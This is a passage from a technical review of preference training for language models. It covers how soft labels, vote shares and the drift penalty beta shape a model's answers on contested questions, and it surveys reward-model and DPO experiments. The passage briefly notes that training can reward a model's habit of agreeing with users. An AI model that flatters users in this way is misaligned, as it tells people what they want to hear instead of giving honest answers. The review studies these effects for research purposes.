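subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, with a multiplier λ for the constraint, yields

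r(y) − β(ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranged, this says that ln π(y) equals ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The constant cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × e^(gap/β).

If the gap reproduces the vote share, the multiplier is (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). Chen, Malladi and colleagues state the result in this form for both RLHF and DPO.

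| Target | Gap | Multiplier at β = 1 | Multiplier at β = 0.5 | Multiplier at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 4,800 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |

If the reference model is equally likely to choose the case for the ban or the case against it, a target of 0.6 trains the model to choose the case for the ban 60% of the time at a beta of 1, and 98% of the time at a beta of 0.1. To get a six-to-four split at the smaller beta, the developer would have to soften the target further, to about 0.51. Users who always get the same opinion therefore cannot infer that the developer trained on hard labels.

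*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as beta shrinks further, the model's probability concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the reference model can produce. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of judges prefer one answer and the developer removes the penalty altogether, the optimal model always gives that answer. The researchers call this disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse".

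IPO changes the odds much less with the same votes. At a beta of 0.1, a six-to-four vote multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a unanimous one by 148. Published values of beta aren't always directly comparable because papers use different conventions. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) multiplies the penalty by 1/β, so its beta of 10 corresponds to 0.1 here.

All these figures describe the optimum, but training usually stops well short of it. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained a model with DPO and looked at pairs where the reference model had given the rejected answer the higher probability. When the model did best on held-out data, training had reversed the order in fewer than 10% of those pairs.

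Part of the reason is that the probabilities of whole texts differ greatly. If a model gives each fragment of text a probability of one half, an answer that is ten fragments longer is about a thousand times less likely. A multiplier of 58 would then offset only about six extra fragments. For a user, the odds between two exact texts matter less than the odds between all the answers that favour the ban and all those that oppose it. If the reward gap is the same whichever two answers from opposite groups are compared, the multiplier also applies to the odds between the groups. A gap of 0.41 at a beta of 0.1 could then strongly affect which side the model takes, while leaving most pairs of individual texts in their original order of probability.

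### What decides a contested case

When the target is close to one half and beta is not too small, the vote has little effect on the trained model's odds, which depend mainly on the reference model's tendencies and on whatever the trained model generalises from uncontested comparisons.

The reference model's habits come from its original training text and from the example answers it has learned to imitate. A neutral target doesn't change those habits, so a model that usually hedges or usually takes a side on public policy will go on doing so. Xiao and colleagues show that the trained model inherits these habits even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Suppose the reference model's odds are nine to one in favour of the ban. At a beta of 1, a six-to-four vote for the ban raises those odds to 13.5 to 1, far from the judges' own split. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing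 the drift penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the trained model's odds match the preferences in the reward model regardless of the reference model's habits.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* also shows a model inheriting the pattern of its training data, in a toy problem with 100 possible actions, a reward that changes steadily from one end to the other, and training data with two peaks. Conservative DPO reproduced the data faithfully and left the most likely action in a low-reward region. Ordinary DPO and geometric weighting moved probability toward higher rewards. Whether reproducing the data is a fault depends on whether a higher reward represents a better answer or only a more popular one.

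A model uses the same parameters for all its comparisons, so training on other topics can change which side it favours on a contested one. Suppose judges on other topics clearly prefer answers that cite figures, and the case for the ban cites more of them. The model might then give that case a gap of 1 before training on a single car-ban vote. At that gap, as the table of pushes shows, a target of 0.6 pulls the gap back down, geometric weighting pushes it slightly further up, and dropping the pair leaves it at 1. With beta at 0.1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the case for the ban by about 22,000. A developer who drops contested comparisons to keep the model neutral may therefore leave it with a strong bias that no judge voted for.

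The influence also runs the other way. In an extreme case, citing figures is the only difference the model can detect between the answers in a pair. Suppose 900 pairs have a vote share of 0.9 and 100 contested pairs have 0.6, with the majority in each preferring the answer with more figures. The model has to give all 1,000 pairs the same gap, and training moves that gap to where the prediction equals the average target, 0.87.

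| Treatment of the 100 contested pairs | Average target | Gap on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label of 1 | 0.91 | 2.31 |
| Dropped | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Vote share of 0.6 | 0.87 | 1.90 |

Softening a tenth of the data in this example weakens what the model learns from the rest. The contested pairs still end up with a gap of 1.90, far above the 0.41 that fits them. A real model can detect many more differences, so this interference is smaller but doesn't disappear. The same happens with any habit that uncontested comparisons reward, including agreeing with the user.

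### Why an even vote does not produce a compromise

A language model trained equally toward two answers can still commit to one each time it responds, because it assigns probabilities to texts. If it is equally likely to write the case for the ban and the case against it, half of its answers will argue for each side, and each can be as committed as if the vote had been unanimous. By contrast, a program that predicts a single number, trained by squared error on one example labelled 20 and another labelled 80, will predict 50.

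Preference training contrasts a better whole response with a worse one, as Lambert explains. An even vote on A and B therefore does not directly determine how likely the model is to write a third text, C, which recommends a partial ban with exemptions for deliveries and disabled drivers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate the general point with three possible answers, only two of which appear in the comparisons. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but does not determine the probability of the third, so infinitely many solutions fit equally well. A model that writes A, B and C with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% fits an even vote exactly, and so does one with 5%, 5% and 90%.

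The probability of C, the compromise, after training depends on the reference model and on C's own reward. If the reference model gives the two one-sided answers 45% each and C 10%, and all three earn the same reward, the full objective leaves those probabilities unchanged. But if judges in other comparisons prefer C to each one-sided answer by six to four, C's reward is 0.41 higher than theirs, and at a beta of 0.1 its probability rises from 10% to about 86%. A model can therefore become much more likely to compromise, but only if compromises earn a higher reward because of judges' preferences or the model's generalisation from other data.

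DPO can also make a third text more likely by accident. Its loss depends only on the ratio between two answers' probabilities, so the loss can fall even when both answers become less likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues note that other researchers have observed this, and that the probability taken from the two answers must go to other texts, possibly undesirable ones. Those could include vague texts, though nothing in the loss favours them.

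The mixture itself is not stable either. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward tends to concentrate a model on one of several good outcomes, and that the drift penalty only opposes this tendency. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies rewards that mark each output as valid or invalid, a small beta can drive a model toward a handful of outputs when it cannot represent the exact optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that the optimum itself tends to be narrow in common settings, including weak penalties and equal rewards.

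How a developer generates answers can also hide the mixture. Many systems draw each fragment at random according to its probability, so repeated requests can produce answers on both sides. If the system always picks the most likely fragment instead, a model with nearly even odds will give the same one-sided answer to every user who asks the same question.

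## What soft-label and preference-strength experiments have found

The mathematics gives the reward gap that a softened target should produce, but real models stop training early and generalize from one comparison to another. Researchers have therefore tested soft labels, margins and down-weighting on trained models, usually to see whether these methods produce a more accurate reward model or answers that win more comparisons. Few looked at contested comparisons separately, and fewer still scored what a model writes about contested questions.

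### Early uses of preference strength

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 2's helpfulness reward model became more accurate when Meta added a margin based on how strongly judges preferred one answer to the other. According to the paper, accuracy improved more on pairs whose answers were easy to tell apart than on closely matched pairs, and Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3.

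Many preference datasets don't record how strongly annotators preferred one answer to the other. In *Secrets of RLHF*, published in January 2024, Wang and colleagues estimated this by training ten reward models on the same Anthropic dialogue data in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the result across the models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, so the models tended to score the rejected answer higher even after training on labels that marked the other answer as better.

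The researchers sorted the pairs by average gap, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest two tenths predicted held-out preferences worse than chance, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. Many of the labels in the lowest two tenths were probably mistakes, because flipping them turned those tenths into useful training data. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest gaps, 54% of those with gaps near zero and 96% of those with the highest.

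In one pair with a gap near zero, the user wanted help with a running routine. Both answers were questions, one about what kind of running interested the user and the other about what kind of program. A reward model learns almost nothing from a hard label on such a pair, but the gap is small because the answers are nearly equal, not because they reflect conflicting values. The method can also miss real conflict, because ten copies of a model may agree about an answer that divides people.

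Soft labels helped noticeably on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences. With hard labels, the training loss on those pairs soon fell almost to zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose, a sign that the model was learning superficial patterns. Soft labels kept the training loss from approaching zero and improved accuracy. The benefit came from preventing memorisation on clear cases, so it provides little evidence about how a model should treat contested ones.

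### Predicting preferences and writing better answers

*Secrets of RLHF* mostly tested reward models. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports experiments that trained a language model, Google's small PaLM 2-XS, on soft labels. The labels came from a larger model, PaLM 2-L, which read both answers and estimated the probability that each was preferable. A label of 0.7 therefore records one model's confidence, not the share of raters who preferred an answer.

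Most labels in the popular datasets were 0.95 or higher. To get more evenly matched pairs, the researchers paired the winning answers with new ones from PaLM 2-L. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful and harmless dialogue, and added a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film. A second version of the plans dataset left out every pair with a label of 0.8 or more. For ordinary DPO, they rounded the same labels to 0 or 1.

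PaLM 2-L then judged the trained models' answers against its own. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won.

| Training | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | Plans | Plans, labels below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 16.2 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| DPO with hard labels | 16.9 | 86.2 | 75.4 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Conservative DPO | 17.2 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 68.6 |
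| Geometric weighting | 19.3 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 85.5 | 86.9 |

Geometric weighting, which gives less weight to pairs where the preference is nearly even, did best throughout. Conservative DPO, which trains toward the soft target itself, fell behind ordinary DPO, which uses hard labels, as the data became less clear-cut. It trailed by 7 points on the plans and by 16 when only the less certain labels remained. Against plans written by GPT-4, conservative DPO won 36% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO won 66%.

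Yet conservative DPO was, on average, the best of the three at predicting which plan the rater would prefer. Ordinary DPO predicted the preference correctly for 94% of pairs like those in its training data, but for only 62% when one plan came from GPT-4 and 66% when one came from GPT-3.5.

The paper attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. The tests always chose the model's most likely next token, and a model that accurately reproduces a spread of preferences may give a mediocre answer the highest probability. Incomplete training could also explain the result. If every target is below 0.8, conservative DPO stops widening the reward gap between the two answers in each pair before it reaches 1.39, so the model stays closer to its starting point, which won only 47.7% of comparisons. Training conservative DPO with a smaller beta would help separate the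 two explanations.

Soft targets do not always make answers worse. With soft labels, IPO's win rate rose from 80.4% to 81.9% on harmless dialogue and from 47.6% to 52.4% on the less certain plans, but fell by about a point on helpful dialogue and on the full set of plans. PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the answers, so all these figures partly measure how well each method taught PaLM 2-L's preferences. They do not show how the models handled contested questions.

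Chittepu and colleagues found a similar conflict between prediction and generation without using soft labels. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models score the answers. Their method uses judgements about which of two comparisons shows the stronger preference. Training widens the gap between the two answers in the stronger comparison until it exceeds the gap in the weaker one, which serves only as a margin.

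Weak preferences influence training as much as strong ones if the developer pairs the comparisons so that each takes the stronger role equally often. Random pairing gives weak preferences less influence because they seldom take that role. The researchers also tested two methods that use the original scores directly. The next table shows win rates against ordinary DPO, with a larger reward model, UltraRM, as judge.

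| Method | Held-out preferences predicted | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | Comparator |
| Score difference as a margin | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Loss weighted by score difference | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Paired comparisons, equal roles | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Paired comparisons, random roles | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The method with equal roles predicted weak preferences much better and strong ones worse. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to noise in the weak comparisons and that this made its answers worse. Weighting the loss by score difference, the simplest form of down-weighting tested, gave only a modest gain. On AlpacaEval, a standard test that corrects for answer length, it scored 11.0% against 11.7% for ordinary DPO, a difference well within the margin of error.

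A weak preference in this dataset means that two answers received similar scores, which can happen when judges all agree that the answers are about equally good. The experiment therefore did not test behaviour on contested questions either. But it does give a second reason not to treat accurate predictions of preferences between similarly scored answers as a sign of better answers.

### Which signals of strength are useful

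A developer can also look for signs of preference strength in how people judged. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) compared three such signals on MultiPref: agreement among the four judges, how strong each judge said their preference was, and response time. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, but some are slower overall, so the researchers compared each judge's response times only with that judge's other times.

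The method puts comparisons into small groups and ranks them from the strongest preference to the weakest, with a fixed score of zero at the bottom. It then trains the reward model to give gaps in the same order. Suppose a group contains one unanimous comparison, with gap g₁, and one contested comparison, with gap g₂. Training maximises

[e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1)] × [e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)].

The first factor rewards the model for giving the unanimous comparison the larger gap. The second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability for the contested comparison. When both gaps are zero, the formula implies that training pushes four times as hard on the unanimous gap as on the contested one. With no other data, both gaps would keep growing, with the contested one roughly half the size of the other. The method therefore preserves the order of the gaps but does not pull the model's probability for a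 contested comparison toward its vote share.

Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the experiment 30 times with different splits of the data and tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of unfamiliar comparisons. Models trained using agreement among judges were 3.0 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the standard method, and they matched its final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using stated preference strength added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Using response time worked poorly, perhaps because MultiPref's judges also had to answer several other questions about each pair.

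Even random rankings improved accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs, though not on RewardBench 2, so some of the gain on familiar data came from the ranking method discouraging overfitting, regardless of whether the rankings were informative. For language, the researchers trained only reward models. They also trained policies for three simulated robots and a driving task, where ranking by preference strength generally helped, but often by less than the margin of error. They discarded ties and did not test how a language model answers contested questions.

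In September 2026, Khorasani and colleagues combined stated preference strength with an estimate of how uncertain the preferences are for each prompt. They divided the prompts into five groups, trained five auxiliary models that each left out a different group, and used each model to compute reward gaps for the group it had not seen. They then trained a small network to predict, from features of the prompt, where those gaps tended to fall short of the margins implied by the stated strengths. The network assigned such prompts a larger noise scale, up to 2, and others a smaller one, down to 0.5. The researchers fixed these scales before training the final language model.

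The scale's effect depends on whether training subtracts the margin before or after dividing by the scale. If it subtracts first, an uncertain prompt needs the same gap as any other, but training pushes less strongly near that gap. If it divides first, an uncertain prompt with a scale of 2 needs twice the gap, which is close to the opposite of softening.

The next table gives win rates against ordinary DPO for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on HelpSteer3, as judged by a separate reward model. Length normalisation divides each answer's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens, so that long answers do not dominate.

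| Method | 400 prompts | 800 further prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins by stated strength | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Learned scale, dividing first | 54.5% | 53.3% |
| Learned scale, subtracting first | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Length normalisation and margins, no learned scale | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Length normalisation, margins and learned scale | 68.0% | 65.3% |

The full method also did best on AlpacaEval, at 21.6%, compared with 17.8% without the learned scale and 16.4% for ordinary DPO. The learned scale clearly helped when combined with length normalisation. Without it, subtracting first beat fixed margins by only about one point. The main results come from a single random seed, so the published error ranges cover variation across test prompts but not across training runs.

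Khorasani and colleagues caution that the learned scale may reflect difficult tasks, unclear instructions or errors in the auxiliary models rather than disagreement among judges. They also prove that, without length normalisation, two prompts can get different scales merely because the answers to one vary more in length. The win rates combine all prompts, so they can't show whether the model became more cautious, vaguer or more agreeable on the contested ones.

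### Reward models on divided votes

To study contested comparisons, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on either majority labels or every individual vote, then tested them on 500 held-out pairs of responses from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The models still scored one response well above the other where judges had split, so the researchers asked whether the size of that gap held any information about disagreement.

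The measure, AUROC, is the probability that the model's output shows more uncertainty about a randomly chosen diverging pair than about a randomly chosen agreed pair. Random guessing gives 0.5. For standard reward models, a smaller gap between the scores of the two responses counts as more uncertainty.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
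| Standard, every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Predicts an average and a spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicts the distribution of scores from 1 to 5 | Not tested | 0.648 |

Standard models did slightly worse than guessing, whichever labels they were trained on. Two large public reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict aggregated helpfulness scores rated the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when judges agreed and 1.22 points apart when they diverged. The average gap was 1.34 points for pairs where some judges significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other.

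The models that predict a spread treat each answer's reward as a bell curve, so two answers can have different averages but wide, overlapping curves. Zhang and colleagues used the difference between two curves to predict how many judges would call an answer slightly better, significantly better or about the same. On MultiPref, this model predicted individual votes as accurately as the standard one (66.4% against 66.3%) while also estimating disagreement. Still, an AUROC of about 0.6 means many errors, so a developer who used the model to find contested pairs would also soften the targets for many pairs that judges agreed on.

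The researchers suggest removing the pairs that such a model flags, or handling them differently. They did not train a language model that way, so their experiment measures preferences on contested comparisons but does not show how the training would affect the responses users read.

### Whether softness stays on contested comparisons

Zhang and colleagues' results show that a developer who softens the car-ban comparison may unintentionally make the model less firm about answers on which judges agree. The next table gives the average probability that each reward model assigned to the answer it scored higher.

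| Pairs | Majority labels | Every vote |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, judges agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| MultiPref, most judges called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HelpSteer2, judges agreed on a winner | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| HelpSteer2, most judges called a tie | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Training on every vote has the same expected effect as training on the vote share, so this is a test of soft targets. In MultiPref, the fall from 0.79 to 0.67 corresponds to a drop in the reward gap from about 1.32 to 0.71. For ties, the gap falls from 0.66 to 0.32. Both gaps shrink by about half, as they would if all the reward model's scores were scaled down by the same factor. The change is similar but smaller in HelpSteer2, where judges disagreed on fewer pairs.

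If every gap halves, the effect on the language model is the same as doubling beta. The developer could halve beta to restore the model's firmness on agreed comparisons, but this would also restore it on contested ones. Lower confidence on agreed pairs may be justified, however. A reward model has only the text to go on and sometimes picks the wrong answer, so 0.67 may be a better estimate of its chance of being right than 0.79.

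Firmness can spread too, as Chen, Yang and colleagues found when they tested models trained only on clear preferences on tied pairs.

The effects of training with a margin seem to spread less. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-70B-Instruct judge each training pair ten times. A unanimous result gave a margin of 1, and a five-to-five split gave a margin of 0. They trained a small reward model, DeBERTa-V3, with these margins and tested it on 150 pairs by comparing its predictions with three people's estimates of how many of ten users would prefer each answer.

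On 106 pairs whose prompts allowed several good answers, the correlation with the estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On 44 pairs with a single correct answer, it barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799. Correlation alone would not show whether all the predictions had shrunk evenly, but the average error on the single-answer pairs also fell slightly, from 0.163 to 0.158. This suggests that the margins did little harm to clear cases. However, the test is small, and the synthetic votes came from sampling one model repeatedly, so they may vary differently from the votes of ten people. Padmakumar and colleagues also measured predictions on subjective prompts rather than a language model's answers to them.

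The best evidence that the effects of softening can stay confined to the data a developer applies it to comes from a language model. In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on soft targets based on how strongly each judge preferred an answer. "Clearly better" counts as 0.9, "slightly better" as 0.7 and a tie as 0.5. The method combines the judges' scores, giving little weight to the judge furthest from the group, and then combines criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, giving more weight to those on which judges agree. The result is the target in conservative DPO's loss.

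These targets differ from vote shares. With the paper's settings, if three judges clearly prefer A and one clearly prefers B, the target on a single criterion is about 0.83, while the vote share is 0.75. An even split still produces a target close to one half. The method therefore softens targets most for the most evenly divided pairs. It gives a lone dissenter less weight than a vote share would, even though the researchers present it as a way to preserve minority views.

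Each model was tested on 200 MultiPref pairs with high agreement and 200 with high disagreement. The last column below shows the average distance between the model's prediction and 0.5 on the high-disagreement pairs, calculated from the reported score.

| Training | Correct on agreed pairs | Distance from 0.5 on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 72.5% | 0.080 |
| DPO, majority labels | 79.5% | 0.100 |
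| SimPO, majority labels | 89.5% | 0.403 |
| Conservative DPO, fixed smoothing of 0.1 | 74.0% | 0.126 |
| Soft targets from judges' agreement | 90.0% | 0.079 |

A model trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model, learned the agreed pairs well but became very confident on disputed ones. Training on targets based on agreement gave equally good accuracy and left the model as close to an even split on disputed pairs as it had been before training. With these targets, the model's AUROC for telling agreed pairs from disputed ones was 0.81, compared with 0.73 before training and 0.75 with ordinary DPO.

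Part of the improvement came from how the method combines judgements. In a separate dataset, where four language models were the judges, ordinary DPO was right on 78.5% of agreed pairs when trained on majority labels and 85.5% when trained on hard labels from the new method. Soft targets raised this to 90.0%. A developer who only switched from majority labels to vote shares might therefore see less benefit.

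These figures are hard to reconcile with those from Zhang and colleagues. In the same two datasets, their standard reward models detected disagreement no better than guessing, and their best alternative reached only 0.65. In Pan and colleagues' test, even the untrained Qwen model did far better than chance. But Pan and colleagues tested selected groups with high and low agreement, which may be easier to tell apart, and they took preferences from a language model instead of a separate reward model. The difference could therefore be due to the test as much as to the training, and separating the two would require running both methods on the same pairs.

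Fixed smoothing did worse than targets based on agreement in every respect. That is unsurprising, since it softens all comparisons equally. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, show that with a smoothing of ε the loss on a comparison becomes

−ln σ(g) + εg,

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty proportional to the gap. The penalty has the same slope for a contested comparison as for a unanimous one, so the softness spreads by design.

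In the GRAM experiments, smoothing had a small effect on accuracy. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 400,000 comparisons to name the better of two answers, a smoothing of 0.1 raised its score on RewardBench from 80.0% to 80.7% but lowered its score on HHH-Alignment from 80.3% to 79.5%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, both scores rose slightly. GRAM itself reached 85.1% on RewardBench with the larger model, but it combines smoothing with an extra stage of training on unlabelled answers. None of these scores separates contested comparisons from the others.

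### What the experiments measured

Pan and colleagues also examined their models' answers to prompts on which judges had disagreed. They measured how much a model's answers overlapped with one another, the share of two-word sequences that were unique, and the answers' entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more widely.

| Training | Overlap between answers | Unique two-word sequences | Entropy |
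|---|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 0.70 | 0.29 | 6.66 |
| DPO, majority labels | 0.74 | 0.23 | 5.75 |
| SimPO, majority labels | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.33 |
| Soft targets from judges' agreement | 0.57 | 0.44 | 6.87 |

Hard labels made the answers more alike, and soft targets made them more varied than they had been before training. But varied answers can still be bland. A model would score well on variety if it argued firmly for the car ban in one answer and against it in the next, but also if it produced a dozen differently worded remarks about weighing all the factors. Pan and colleagues did not measure which of these happened.

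Win rates are even less informative about the four predictions, because automated judges have their own biases. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a language model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people had disagreed, about as often as in pairs on which they had agreed (73.1%). When people had disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. For vague requests, it scored answers that covered several readings an average of 8.5 out of 10, and answers that asked the user to clarify 6.9.

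A softened model that asked more clarifying questions would tend to lose such comparisons, even if users found the questions helpful. A model that covered every possible reading of a prompt without committing to one might win them. A change in win rate therefore doesn't show whether softening made the model blander.

The table below shows what each study's main results cover. Two studies measured how confident models were about contested comparisons, which is relevant to overconfidence, but none measured blandness, evasiveness or sycophancy.

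| Study | What the researchers trained | Main outcome | Contested comparisons examined separately | Text on contested questions scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *Secrets of RLHF* | Mainly reward models | Accuracy | Only by estimated strength | No |
| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* | Language model | Win rate, accuracy | No | No |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Language model | Win rate, accuracy | Only by difference in score | No |
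| Kaufmann and colleagues | Reward models, simulated control policies | Accuracy, task performance | No | No |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Language models | Win rate, length | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reward models | Accuracy, confidence, detection of disagreement | Yes | No |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Reward model | Match with estimated vote shares | Prompts with several good answers | No |
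| Pan and colleagues | Language model | Accuracy, confidence, variety | Yes | Variety only |
| Wang and colleagues, *GRAM* | Reward models | Accuracy | No | No |

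## Whether softening makes answers bland

None of those experiments measured blandness, so the prediction rests on an argument and indirect evidence. That evidence is easy to misread because a balanced or honestly uncertain answer can look bland at first. For example, a user who asks whether their city should ban cars from its centre might get any of three replies.

- **Bland:** "Banning cars from a city centre is a complex issue with many factors to consider. Every city is different, so it is important to listen to all voices and find the right balance."
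- **Balanced:** "Supporters expect cleaner air and fewer people hit by cars on the busiest streets. Opponents point to traders who need deliveries and people who can't walk from the ring road. Much depends on whether you would accept longer journeys for some in return for safer streets."
- **Uncertain:** "A ban would almost certainly cut exhaust fumes in the centre. I can't tell whether shops would lose trade, because that depends on how many of their customers come by car. The council could find out with a survey."

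The first reply could answer a question about phones in schools if a few nouns were changed. The second doesn't take a side but explains what each side wants. The third gives a definite answer where possible and states which fact is missing. A scorer who checked only whether an answer recommended a ban would score all three the same.

Sameness is also different from blandness, because it describes many answers together. A model that gave every user the balanced reply would be repetitive but not bland. Jiang and colleagues found that even different companies' models write similar answers to open-ended requests. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Many models compared time to a river, which is repetitive but still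 a definite image.

### From softer targets to inoffensive answers

The argument that softening makes answers bland rests on the idea that much of the pressure to take a side comes from contested comparisons, where an answer that does so pleases some judges and annoys others. Softening removes most of that pressure. Judges still agree about safe qualities such as politeness and tidy structure, so training keeps rewarding those at full strength, and answers gradually become more inoffensive.

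Softening shifts influence from contested pairs to those on which judges agree. Suppose judges split six to four on 39 of every 100 pairs, roughly the share of diverging pairs in MultiPref, and agree on the rest. With hard labels, every pair has equal weight in the first step of DPO, so the contested pairs supply 39% of the total. With vote shares as targets, each contested pair has a fifth of the weight of an agreed pair, and together the contested pairs supply about 11%.

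Whether softening makes answers bland depends on what the model would otherwise have learned from the contested pairs. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, few of those pairs were about taking a side. A small beta can also turn the weakened training signal into a firm preference.

### Which answer the majority prefers

The argument also assumes that the majority in a contested pair tends to favour the more committed answer. If six of ten judges prefer a bland reply about cars to one that argues for a ban, a hard label trains the model toward blandness, and softening weakens that push. None of the studies described so far sorted contested pairs by whether the majority chose the more committed answer, so the direction of softening's effect on blandness is unknown.

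Majorities may favour bland answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people prefer text that sounds familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, people tended to rate an answer as more helpful if a base model, one trained only to predict text, assigned it a higher probability. The result held with two base models. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or detail, so some of that preference may reflect quality rather than familiarity. Still, "this is a complex issue" is a very familiar opening, and a mild preference for familiar text could decide many close votes in favour of answers that begin that way.

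Hard labels would magnify that mild preference. Suppose each judge has a 55% chance of preferring the familiar answer, and ten judges vote on each of many similar pairs. The familiar answer wins about 66% of the pairs that don't end in a tie. A model that fits the majority labels learns a reward gap of 0.66, compared with 0.20 if it fits the vote shares. At a beta of 0.1, the larger gap multiplies the odds of the familiar answer by about 710 and the smaller one by about 7. If familiar answers are bland, softening in this case makes the model less bland than hard labels would.

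Reward models favour some opinions over others. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven public reward models to score each possible answer to survey questions, then converted the scores into shares that add up to 1. On questions from PRISM, the match between these shares and the respondents' answers ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. On a second set of survey questions, the models were on average closest to the views of people from the American South with less formal education.

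Elle also tested reward models on BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes that each include "unknown" as an option. Some models leaned toward the stereotyped answer and others toward "unknown", so they did not consistently favour taking a side over staying noncommittal.

Elle argues that reward models which rank answers in the same order will produce the same language model. At the optimum, that is true only if training has no drift penalty. With one, softening can change what a model writes even if every ranking stays the same.

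### What clear comparisons teach

Judges may agree about more than politeness. All ten might well prefer the balanced reply about cars to the bland one, and softening would then leave the training target for that comparison unchanged. Softening would make answers blander only if the comparisons judges agree on reward safe qualities more than specific content.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used 160,800 pairs of dialogues from Anthropic to examine which features of text a small open reward model rewards. A language model labeled each dialogue for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the score. Other things being equal, an earlier version of the reward model that had not been trained on these dialogues scored harmless text 0.85 points below harmful text. The later version scored harmless text 2.09 points above harmful text, on a scale about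 15 points wide.

Positive sentiment and eloquence also earned credit, which fits the argument, though the credit for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Helpfulness was also among the most rewarded features, and a helpful answer usually has to be specific. Revel and colleagues did not separate pairs on which people agreed from pairs on which they might have disagreed, so the credit could have come from either kind.

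Small stylistic preferences may also add up. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the phrase "rather than", which appeared about seven times as often in research papers on language technology in 2026 as in 2019. In two preference datasets judged by people, answers containing the phrase had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of being preferred, after controlling for length, but in two datasets judged by language models, the figures were 0.99 and 1.09.

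Odds of 1.37 to 1 are a vote split of about 58 to 42. If a reward model matched that preference exactly, training with a beta of 0.1 would multiply the odds of choosing the answer with the phrase by about 23. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that preference training turns slight preferences into strong habits, but they found no sign of this in their own test. They had Tülu 3 8B, an open model, write papers at three stages of its post-training. The phrase was rare at all three stages, and no more common at the end than after the model had learned from example answers.

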